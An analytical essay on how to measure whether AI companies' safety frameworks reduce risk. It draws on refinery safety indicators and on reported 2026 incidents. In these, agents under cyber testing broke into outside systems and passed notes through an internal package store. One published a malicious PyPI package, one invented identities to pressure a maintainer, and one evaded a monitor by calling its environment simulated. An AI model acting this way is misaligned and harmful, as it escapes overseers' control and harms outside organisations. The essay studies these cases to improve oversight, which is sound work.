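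The 12% figure also depends on treating the company-years as independent, which they aren't. AI companies train their models in similar ways and hire some of the same contractors. Anthropic has found four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during tests, and the same outside firm built all four tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls this a problem in the supply chain for evaluations and cites the site's earlier report of breaches at three labs involving one vendor. If a single shared weakness could cause a catastrophe at any of eight companies, their 24 company-years may provide little more evidence than three independent ones.

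The risk has also changed from year to year. Models in 2023 could not have broken into Hugging Face, so the lack of serious incidents that year is almost no evidence about what models will do in 2027.

### What refineries count instead of explosions

Oil refineries have a similar problem, because a refinery can run for decades without an explosion. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. The refinery had a low rate of ordinary workplace injuries, such as falls, but that rate was a poor measure of the risk that flammable liquid would escape.

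The American Petroleum Institute later wrote a standard, RP 754, that sorts warning signs into four tiers. Tier 1 covers the most serious releases of dangerous material, and Tier 2 covers smaller ones. Tier 3 covers close calls, such as when pressure passes a safe limit and a relief valve opens. Tier 4 covers routine safety work, such as whether staff inspect critical equipment on time. A refinery may go years without a Tier 1 event, so its managers learn mostly from the lower tiers.

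HSG254, a guide from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, divides the evidence into lagging and leading indicators. A lagging indicator records that something has gone wrong, such as a leak. A leading indicator, such as the share of alarms tested on schedule, shows whether people are keeping a safeguard in working order. HSG254 recommends using both for each important safeguard. If staff complete every inspection and the pipes still leak, the inspections probably cover the wrong things.

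Minor leaks can serve as a proxy for explosions only because the two share causes, such as corroded pipes. Falls from ladders are unrelated to either. AI researchers know much less about which small failures come before large ones. An agent breaking out of a test environment is an obvious warning about loss of control but very weak evidence about the chance of an engineered pandemic.

An equivalent list for AI would include at least these six indicators:

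| Indicator | What it measures | Who reports it | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents and near misses | Harm, or attempts that nearly caused it | Companies, victims and government testers | Lagging, but an early warning of something worse |
| Reports under SB 53 | Incidents that meet California's legal definition | Companies, to the state | Lagging |
| Misuse detected and blocked | Dangerous attempts that a company noticed | Companies | Mixed |
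| Trials with novices | How far a model helps people with dangerous tasks | Companies and outside researchers | Leading |
| Unsafe behaviour in tests | How often a model breaks rules in staged situations | Companies and government testers | Leading |
| Risk rating | A company's overall judgement of the danger | The company | A summary of the others |

### The agents that attacked real systems in 2026

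The clearest near misses so far came in 2026, when AI agents that were supposed to be taking cybersecurity tests attacked real organisations.

| Where it happened | How the agents got online | What they did | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | They exploited flaws in OpenAI's internal systems | Broke into Hugging Face and took over an OpenAI research cluster | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later |
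| Anthropic, four incidents | A test partner's machines had a connection that neither company knew about | Gained access to outside organisations' systems | Anthropic searched its old records after OpenAI's disclosure |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models | The testers gave them access on purpose | Tried to plant malicious code in a public software project | AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic |

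Meta's incident that summer was much like Anthropic's.

OpenAI had several warning signs before the Hugging Face incident. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) dates the first to May 12, when an agent in training left a note for other agents in an internal store of software packages. Two weeks later an agent used the store to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed some of this activity. In June agents gained administrator access to the store, and on July 4 they crashed it by overloading it.

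The security team fixed the flaws it knew about and rebuilt the store. But the people leading the response did not understand that agents had been using the store as a message board, so OpenAI resumed its tests. By July 8 the agents had a new message board, and on July 11 they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. A refinery would have classed the earlier events as Tier 3. These events occurred over two months, but OpenAI did not recognize in time how they were connected.

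OpenAI also found afterwards that agents had been probing the limits of their environments more often, and increasingly sharing data with each other without permission, during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible. Both trends would have been good leading indicators if OpenAI had been tracking them closely enough to act.

#### Three incidents became four without a new attack

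Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three break-ins, the earliest in April. Anthropic began its search on July 23 and checked 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have got online, whether or not it did. In one break-in, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public store for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

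Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000, but btw.media rightly warns against treating this as a failure rate, because the runs differed in model, test, configuration and opportunity. Most of them may have given Claude no reason to attack anything outside the test.

The first search also missed some records. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. According to its later assessment, Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress, had asked whether the company could affirm that the first three incidents were the only ones. The count rose from three to four in August only because Anthropic had looked harder.

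Even the larger search may have missed something. Its first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed, and an AI reviewer that reads a model's justification for its actions may accept it. When Anthropic tested one of its AI monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because Mythos 5 had written in its reasoning that the environment was simulated. When researchers removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

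Anthropic also changed its explanation of the cause. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since its models had been told they were offline and seemed to believe it. Researchers then reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, editing the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model generally continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The early classification of an incident is therefore less reliable than the fact that it happened.

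#### What the British tests add

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 invented several identities to pressure the maintainer of a software project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being vigilant.

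Mythos 5 was responsible for nine of the ten runs, which is 21% of the 43 it took part in. GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for the other, which is 3% of its 35. These rates are far higher than one in 47,000, but the conditions were different. AISI had deliberately switched off the filters that block cyberattacks and given the agents internet access. Some of the tasks were also misconfigured, so the agents had no apparent permitted way to solve them. The runs weren't independent either, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

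AISI stresses that its agents did not escape from their test environment, but *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) groups the case with two further escapes that OpenAI disclosed on the same day. It is also debatable whether Anthropic's agents escaped, because they used a connection that someone had left open. The number of "escapes" in 2026 therefore depends heavily on the definition, and a count of unauthorised actions against outsiders would be more useful.

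A fall in that count could also mislead, because running fewer tests gives agents fewer chances to misbehave. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident and resumed most of its work only at the end of September, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Refineries correct for changes in activity by dividing the number of events by hours worked. AI companies have no agreed equivalent, though hours of agent activity with internet access would be a sensible start.

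Public incident databases are an even worse basis for trends. OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026) is an incident monitor entry that records the publication of Anthropic's August Risk Report. Its AI-generated summary also states that Anthropic is withholding Model 2 because of safety concerns, but the company had said it never intended to release the model. Ranking companies by such entries would penalise them for disclosure, as would counting the lapses they admit.

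### Reports to the state of California

SB 53 should eventually provide a more consistent count of safety incidents. A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state does not have to publish its first anonymised summary of these reports until 2027, so there is no official public figure yet.

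The figure may be very low when it arrives. The law counts the theft of a model's weights, or the loss of control of a model, only if it results in death or bodily injury. It also counts harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The last category is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. None of the agent incidents in 2026 is known to have injured anyone, so most would have to fit this last category to count. The law mainly covers the equivalent of Tier 1 events at refineries, which are too rare to learn much from.

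California may expand its incident reporting rules. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, describes a September executive order that asked state agencies for recommendations, including on expanded incident reporting, by November 16. Two days after that deadline, in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the Governor of California announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight. The Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues considers how the state should triage the information it receives, which would matter much more if companies had to report near misses. A wider definition of a reportable incident would also make the total jump in the year it changed, so totals from before and after would not be comparable.

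### Misuse that companies caught

Companies also report attempts to misuse their models. In September, Anthropic (2026) published case studies from December 2025 to August 2026 and tried to judge how much AI had increased the speed, scale and depth of each operation. That month it also disclosed that it had blocked multiple accounts for using its models in ways that could support biological weapons development (McPhillips, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*).

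"Multiple accounts" isn't a rate, and even an exact number would be hard to interpret. It could double because there were twice as many dangerous users, because Anthropic had improved its filters, or because it had started blocking milder requests. A count of zero can be worse than a high one, since it may mean the filters weren't running. According to The Next Web, 133 million contractor conversations ran without Anthropic's biological weapons filters, which would have recorded no blocked requests in any of them, whatever the contractors had asked.

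Testing the filters gives a better idea of how well they work. MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025) reports that AISI got past the safeguards of every model it tested, but that doing so took 40 times longer than it had two years before. This is real progress, and the measure doesn't depend on how many criminals tried to get past the filters. But the figure is a year old, and it covers only the time experts need to find a working method. The next person may need only a few minutes once somebody posts that method online.

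### Trials with novices

Researchers can test whether a model makes dangerous work easier by giving it to one group of novices, giving another group only the internet, and comparing the results. Companies, AISI and independent groups have all run such studies.

The results depend on the task. In the system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, Anthropic described a trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with the model scored 63% on average, about two and a half times the 25% scored by those without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted harmless laboratory tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus. Of those with AI models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone.

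The laboratory trial is the more realistic of the two, because carrying out a written plan also takes manual skill and the experience to recognize when a cell culture has gone wrong. But those percentages represent about four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a doubling in the success rate. The group with AI also did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. The participants used models from mid-2025, which are now several generations old. A trial like this takes months to run and publish, so people will nearly always have stopped using the tested models by the time the results appear.

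Averages are also a poor guide to risk. A model could be useless to 99 novices out of 100 and still be very dangerous if it enables the other one to build a working weapon.

### How often models misbehave in tests

Tests of behaviour are quicker and cheaper, and companies can run them on every new model. Anthropic built simulations of the summer's incidents. In one, the model attempts a hacking exercise that can't be solved within the permitted scope, while an AI auditor tries to draw out bad behaviour. Another gives the model ordinary software tasks that it can't finish without going outside its sandbox, the isolated computer it works in.

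| Model | Took a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The two tests rank the models differently. Mythos 5.1 did something severely harmful in a third of the hacking runs, although someone who saw only the sandbox results would conclude that it had stopped misbehaving. In a simplified copy of the Hugging Face attack, none of Anthropic's production models attacked, including Mythos 5. A single rate therefore describes a model in only one situation, and companies should publish rates for several situations.

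The newest figures look much better, though they come from a different test, in which Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

Part of this improvement is probably real. Anthropic has removed faulty training tasks that rewarded cheating and added others that reward a model for giving up when a task is impossible. In one experiment, extra training of this kind reduced the average score for biased reasoning from about 5.2 to 2.8 on a ten-point scale. The released version of Mythos 5, which came from the same starting point, scored about 4.1.

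But companies soon start aiming for a good score on a published measure, and they can improve their score by training on situations that resemble the test. The earlier improvement in Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 is fairly convincing because Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely when it trained them, so it could hardly have been aiming at the measure. Anthropic has since added tests for these behaviours to its pre-release checks. Mythos 5.2 came out after that, so its results are weaker evidence. There is no evidence that Anthropic trained the model to pass, but outsiders would have more reason to trust a score on a test the company had never seen.

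#### When the early warning was too small to notice

Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 before its release did not show how badly the model could behave, though they did contain a hint. The company had trained two versions, one with some early training tasks designed to teach the model to respect boundaries and one without. The version without the tasks did slightly worse on Anthropic's alignment tests, but the gap was within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic released that version because employees found it much more pleasant to use. The company now calls leaving out the tasks a mistake.

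Most small changes are noise, so reacting to every one would be impractical. A company can instead decide in advance how large a drop it will tolerate, and run enough tests to detect a drop of that size. Otherwise it will be tempted to dismiss a bad result as noise when it likes the product.

#### Models that suspect a test

All these rates are harder to interpret when a model can detect that it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test.

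Suppose a model always follows the rules when it suspects a test and breaks them 20% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of runs, evaluators will measure a rate of 0.04 × 20%, or 0.8%. If it never suspected a test in real use, it would break the rules 25 times as often there as in the evaluation. Nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 behaves like this, but a measured rate of 3.1% can't rule it out.

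Researchers can look in a model's written reasoning for suspicions that it is being tested, but models don't always write them down. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed that awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. The previous model identified evaluations less often (72%) but disclosed its awareness more often (11%). *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) finds that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some of them faster than AISI had expected.

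One response is to make tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) placed four models in a simulated AI company as research assistants, with opportunities to sabotage safety research. It also examined whether the models could tell this scenario from real use. That check ought to be standard practice, because a low rate of sabotage is much better evidence if the model couldn't tell the difference.

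Suspecting a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, every model that did something severely harmful had correctly described the situation as fake in some way. A model that would never attack a real company might still attack an obvious imitation of one. This explanation is weaker for Mythos 5, which used the same reasoning on the real internet. Still, evaluators often can't tell whether the rate of harmful behavior they measured is too high or too low.

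Evaluators may also miss some of what a model does in a test. AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower limits because the AI monitor that looks for cheating can miss cases. In one test that was accidentally impossible to complete, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems. This set off a security alert, and AISI caught the attempt because it was so blatant.

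### Anthropic's rating of its own risk

A company's risk rating is supposed to combine all this evidence. Anthropic has rated the risk from misalignment several times, first in a practice report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025).

| Date | Models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Those in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
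| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, "but higher than for previous models" |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and the internal Model 2 | Low |

Axios reports that Anthropic cited the recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised the rating in August. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an ai.rud.is blog post about the report, Anthropic also raised its rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons in hindsight, after learning about the eleven months without filters. Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low" but was less confident in it, because the models had become too good for the most useful tests.

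Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low" is informative because it was against the company's interest, but it is much less useful as a measurement. The ratings are words, not probabilities, so a reader can't tell whether the risk doubled or rose tenfold. In April the company had already judged the risk to be higher than before, but it kept the same label. A rating can also change because Anthropic has learned more, not only because its models have changed. When Anthropic rated the biological risk in February, the filters were not running on contractors' conversations, a gap it closed in April. The change in August therefore corrected an earlier underestimate and didn't mean that the risk had just risen.

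The argument behind the misalignment rating depends heavily on detecting misbehavior. In the August report, Anthropic maintains that its models are unlikely to be able to misbehave in secret, so it treats the lack of observed sabotage as evidence that there has been little or none. This is reasonable, but the rating can only be as reliable as the company's searches. When Anthropic rated the risk from Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible" in February, it did not know that an early version of the model had broken into outside systems in January. It discovered the break-in in August.

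## Can a good outcome be credited to the framework?

Suppose Anthropic's rating was right and its models posed a low risk of catastrophe in the summer of 2026. To credit its RSP for this, an evaluator would have to show that the risk would have been higher without the policy, which is harder than measuring the risk.

The risk could be low because the models can't yet cause the harm. Laws may have required safeguards, or customers may have demanded them, since few banks would keep buying from a company whose agents break into other firms' systems. Staff may have wanted the safeguards and built them without being told to. Or the framework may have led the company to build safeguards it otherwise wouldn't have, or to build them sooner.

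If the models can't do the harm, the other explanations become very hard to test. A model can cause a catastrophe by pursuing its own aims only if it is capable of it, it tries, and the safeguards fail. With invented probabilities of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10 and 1 in 2, the overall risk is 1 in 20,000. A second company has an equally capable model but safeguards that fail only 1 time in 100, so its risk is 1 in a million. Neither company is likely to have a catastrophe while anyone is studying it, so both would pass an outcome test despite the difference in their safeguards. That difference would affect outcomes much more if the chance that the models are capable rose to 1 in 2, because the first company's risk would then be 1 in 40 and the second's 1 in 2,000.

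### METR's review of the misalignment rating

The best example of this problem is METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on October 20. It examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July.

METR worked only from the internal version of the August Risk Report and calls its review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. METR reports that it made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but did not change its conclusions.

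The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk. But they thought the models' limited capabilities kept the risk down more than safeguards or alignment training did. They called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

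Anthropic's own argument relies on more than its models' limited capabilities. In the Risk Report, Anthropic first argues that its models are unlikely to be able to misbehave in secret. It then makes three claims about how well aligned they are, and two about whether safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if they were misaligned. Anthropic is least confident about safeguards in the worst case, where a model has a severe, undiscovered misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere. It considers its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe in that case.

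The RSP deserves some credit for safeguards, and perhaps for some of the alignment work. It deserves almost none for the models' limitations, because Anthropic is working hard to remove them. If METR is right, a company with the same models and no framework would probably also have posed a low risk in July. So Anthropic passes the outcome test, but the result is weak evidence about whether its framework works.

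METR's doubt about detection also weakens the result. As an invented example, suppose someone is 80% confident that the risk is low, and Anthropic's methods would rate it "low" 95% of the time if it is low and 70% of the time if it is high. After seeing a "low" rating, that person should be 0.76 ÷ (0.76 + 0.14), or about 84%, confident. The increase is small because the methods would probably have given the same rating either way.

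The safeguards may still have helped. Jurkovic and colleagues were judging which explanation mattered most, and they couldn't measure how much each safeguard contributed by reading one document. The framework also deserves some credit for the review, since version 3 requires Risk Reports.

#### How long limited capabilities can keep the risk low

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had already cited limited capabilities as a reason to think the risk was low. METR (2026) wrote in May that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's rating for automated research if it had relied only on the evidence in the February Risk Report. It agreed because later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that Claude Opus 4.6 had automated a key field, suggested that the model couldn't do the research.

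Incidents can also go undiscovered until after a risk has been assessed. METR (2026) reviewed a separate report on sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was very low, partly because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Neither METR nor Anthropic knew about the January break-in yet. It happened during a test, so METR's statement about public use was still true, but the known record of incidents was incomplete.

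Limited capabilities are becoming a less dependable explanation for good outcomes. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still thought the model probably couldn't automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model made poor choices about what to measure and which information to prioritise. By November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. An evaluator may therefore struggle to tell when models become capable of causing a catastrophe and the company starts depending on its safeguards to prevent one.

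### Designs that could do better

No published study appears to have used any of the following designs to test whether a safety framework reduced risk, though researchers have done some of the groundwork.

| Design | What it compares | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison between labs | Labs with a given commitment and similar labs without it | The same measure of risk at every lab |
| Staggered adoption | Labs that have just adopted a commitment and labs that adopt it later | Regular measurements that begin before the first adoption |
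| Before and after | One lab on either side of a change in its framework | A change that did not coincide with anything else important |
| Tracing a safeguard | What a lab decided and what it would otherwise have done | Internal records and candid interviews |
| Removing a safeguard | The same model with and without the safeguard | A secure test environment and the lab's cooperation |

#### Comparing labs

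METR took a first step toward a common measure in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which it assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same month. All four have frameworks, so a researcher would have to compare the companies on something narrower, such as whether each had promised to monitor every agent it runs internally.

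Four labs are too few to rule out chance. Suppose the two safest labs were the two that had made this promise. There are six ways to choose two labs from four, so chance alone would produce this result one time in six. With twelve labs split evenly, there are 924 ways, and a clear difference could be statistically convincing. But, as with the climate plans Millard-Ball studied, the labs that made the promise may already have been the more careful ones.

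The labs also copy one another. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that researchers at AI companies read rivals' papers, system cards and risk reports to learn how those companies handle problems such as monitoring. She explains that companies find it hard to share such details privately, so they learn mainly from each other's published work.

Suppose one lab promises to monitor its agents and cuts serious incidents from ten a year to five. A second lab promises nothing, but reads about the monitoring, copies most of it and goes from ten to six. Comparing the two labs would suggest that the promise prevented one incident a year, when it actually prevented nine across both. Copying therefore makes a useful commitment look less effective. Cotra thinks the published documents often aren't detailed enough to be as helpful as they could be, so labs probably copy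 imperfectly. Imperfect copying leaves a larger difference between labs for researchers to find, but it's bad for safety.

#### Using the dates of adoption

Companies adopted their frameworks at different times, so a researcher could check whether risk fell more at companies that had just adopted a commitment than at those that hadn't yet done so. Krause and colleagues used this method to study cities with emissions inventories.

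Safeguards can look harmful because companies are supposed to add them when their models become dangerous. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. A company that adds filters at that point may still be at greater risk than it was the year before, because its model is so much stronger. A strong medicine looks harmful in the same way if doctors give it only to the sickest patients.

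This design could still work for something narrow, such as how hard it is to get past a company's filters. Researchers could attack old models, with their original filters, using the same methods on each to get comparable results from before and after each company made its commitment. But only the companies have these old versions, if they have kept them. A filter from 2024 might also do badly only because attackers have since learned better methods, so researchers would have to include the methods people used at the time. The number of major companies without frameworks, which researchers need for comparison, is also shrinking.

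#### Comparing one lab before and after

METR's four-company project might be more useful if METR repeated it, because regular assessments could show whether a company's risk changed when it rewrote its framework. In a June progress report, METR (2026) says the project showed how to assess a company's risk periodically, which it considers much more promising than assessing single models as they go on sale.

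METR's first assessment covered February 16 to March 16, and Anthropic happened to publish version 3 of its RSP during that period, on February 24. A later assessment using the same method could treat that month as a rough baseline. But Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally the same day it published version 3, so a later change in risk could be due to the new policy, the new model, or both. METR could use the other three companies to estimate how much risk was rising everywhere, but only Anthropic made both changes on the same day, so the comparison would not separate their effects.

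Researchers can agree on what happened and still disagree about the cause. In British tests, Mythos 5 attacked real people. Anthropic and AISI both found it the most aggressive of the models they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). But they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because those models detected that they were being tested. If training was the cause, an evaluator would still have to find out whether the framework influenced it.

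#### Tracing a safeguard back to a decision

In tracing, the evaluator starts with a safeguard that works and goes back to the meeting where someone approved the money or staff for it. The evaluator then reads what people wrote before that decision, finds out what other options they were considering, and looks for signs that the framework changed the decision.

Two people at Anthropic have explained its filters against biological weapons differently. Karnofsky credits the RSP with making them as strong as they are. Amodei, in a reply to a critic reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), says the company has very strong biological safeguards because it saw concerning results in trials of how much its models help people, and because it has seen and blocked possible attempts at misuse. These explanations can both be true, because the policy required Anthropic to look for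 dangerous abilities and so may be part of the reason it ran the trials.

An evaluator could start with the order of events. SB 53 can't be why Anthropic activated the filters in May 2025, since California didn't enact it until that September, though the company may have expected a law like it. If the researchers who built the filters got their funding before the worrying trial results came in, Karnofsky's explanation becomes more likely. The evaluator could also compare the filters with Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, which no threshold in the RSP required. If Anthropic built the biological safeguards much earlier relative to the danger, or spent far more on them, the policy may be the reason, but its staff may instead consider engineered pandemics worse than cyberattacks.

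This design doesn't need many companies, but it does need a lot of access. The October reviewers didn't have it. In Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, which would make tracing more feasible. (The announcement is itself hard to attribute. Anthropic cites its own pledge from the month before and also a White House accord in which companies promised to work with outside evaluators.)

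Even an evaluator with access to a lab's internal evidence may not be able to tell whether the framework caused a good outcome. In its study of research speed at Anthropic, METR found that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it. People's memories of why they funded something two years ago are likely to be worse evidence. An evaluator should therefore give much more weight to a budget request written at the time than to a later interview.

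#### Taking the safeguard away

The most rigorous design is to run the same model on the same tasks, randomly assigning each run to have the safeguard or not. Any consistent difference between the two groups is then due to the safeguard.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that cybersecurity tests normally run without the safeguards that come with released models. The British hacking exercise described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) was one such test. To estimate how much the safeguards would have helped, AISI would need a matching set of runs with them switched on. If the safeguards cut Mythos 5's rate of unsanctioned actions from 21% to 5%, about 70 independent runs with safeguards and 70 without would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level.

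That is a small number of runs by the standards of these companies, but the experiment needs careful design. If a filter blocks a hacking exercise entirely, it prevents every harmful action, but researchers learn very little, so they need tasks that the filter allows. They also need to cut the tests off from the internet, because an earlier experiment led to the harassment of a real software developer. Alignment training is harder to remove than a filter, because the company has to train a second version of the model without it, much as Anthropic did with the boundary tasks for Mythos 5.

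Removing a safeguard shows what the safeguard does. To credit the framework with that effect, an evaluator would also have to trace how the framework influenced the company's decision to install the safeguard. Suppose a filter blocks 90% of dangerous requests, and internal records show that the company would have installed it a year later without its framework. The framework then deserves credit for the requests the filter blocked in the first year, but not for later ones.

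This combination is much more practical than a statistical comparison between companies, because there are only about a dozen and they read one another's documents. It works best for safeguards against misuse, which people attack often enough to measure. It would be much harder to apply to a promise to pause, because the evaluator would have to estimate the harm from a model the company never built.

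### Effects through law and industry norms

Some people would object that all of these designs measure effects in the wrong place. Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which a leading company raises the standard for everyone by showing that AI can be built responsibly. In his reply to the critic, he lists Anthropic's part in SB 53 first among safety decisions that disadvantaged the company, and says Anthropic argued for a stronger law than the one California passed.

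If this view is right, a comparison between labs could find no difference even if frameworks had made the whole industry safer. Once a law requires every large developer to publish and follow a framework, careful and careless companies both have one. One of Karnofsky's original goals for frameworks was to let companies try out safety practices that governments could later require. He thinks lawmakers are much more willing to require something that companies already do.

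Some evidence for this view goes beyond the companies' own claims. GovAI's researchers, who have criticised parts of Anthropic's policy, regard company frameworks as a foundation for several laws. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a long essay against that strategy, grants that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. Cotra's conversations with researchers show how this could happen, since risk reports are among the documents those researchers learn from.

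The argument is right about what comparisons between labs would miss, but it still depends on whether frameworks work inside a company. If a framework does little to reduce risk at the company that writes it, a law such as SB 53 that requires every large developer to write one won't reduce risk much either, except through additions such as penalties and incident reports. Karnofsky himself doesn't think governments have come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or pauses.

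Influence on the law can also be for the worse. Nathan Calvin, the critic Amodei was answering, points to a draft bill Anthropic shared with Congress that would have overridden significant parts of state law. He also objects that the separate framework Anthropic wrote to comply with the law has no binding provisions on how the company uses models internally. Amodei concedes that the company could have handled the bill better, but says the compliance framework needs to be flexible. Anyone who credits Anthropic with SB 53 should also count the draft bill against it. Neither is clearly an effect of the RSP, because a company can lobby for or against a law whatever its framework requires.

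Researchers could also use tracing to study this wider influence. They could compare successive drafts of SB 53 with the frameworks companies had already published, and ask the people who wrote the bill what they would have proposed if no company had had a framework. Within the industry, they could look for a safeguard that one lab described publicly and a rival then adopted, and check whether the rival's staff cited the first lab's document when they requested funding for it.

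## Who can judge, and what would a full assessment look like?

To trace a safeguard back to a decision, a judge needs budget requests, meeting minutes and logs, all of which the company holds. An assessment therefore depends on how many of these records the judge can see, and the public benefits only if the judge can report what is in them. None of the possible judges does well on all four of access, independence, skill and freedom to publish.

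| Possible judge | Access | Independence | Skill | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own staff | Everything | Very little | High | Whatever their managers approve |
| A hired compliance reviewer | Whatever the contract covers | Limited, because the company pays | Better at checking procedures than at judging models | Set by the contract |
| An embedded assessor | Anything from a few models to nearly what employees see | Often unpaid, but the company can end the arrangement | High, but with few people | Its own report, minus redactions |
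| A public authority | Whatever the law lets it demand | Greatest | Depends on whether it can recruit specialists | Limited by confidentiality rules |

### The company and the reviewers it hires

A company's staff can search records that nobody else can see, but they may need a reason to look. Anthropic found its fourth break-in only while gathering transcripts to share with METR.

A second opinion from inside the company isn't worth much. Anthropic's August Risk Report includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of misalignment risk. Claude may well catch errors of logic, but it is poorly suited to reviewing an assessment of whether models like Claude can be trusted.

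*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 paper from GovAI, examines having an independent outsider check whether a company is following its framework. Such a review can make the company more likely to comply and can reassure its board, its staff and the public. The drawbacks are that the reviewer may leak secrets, the review costs money, and a bad result can hurt the company's reputation. The paper suggests reducing these problems by borrowing practices from other industries.

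It then covers six practical questions: who does the review, what information they use, how they assess compliance, what they disclose, how their findings affect development and deployment, and when the review takes place. For each question it proposes a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive approach.

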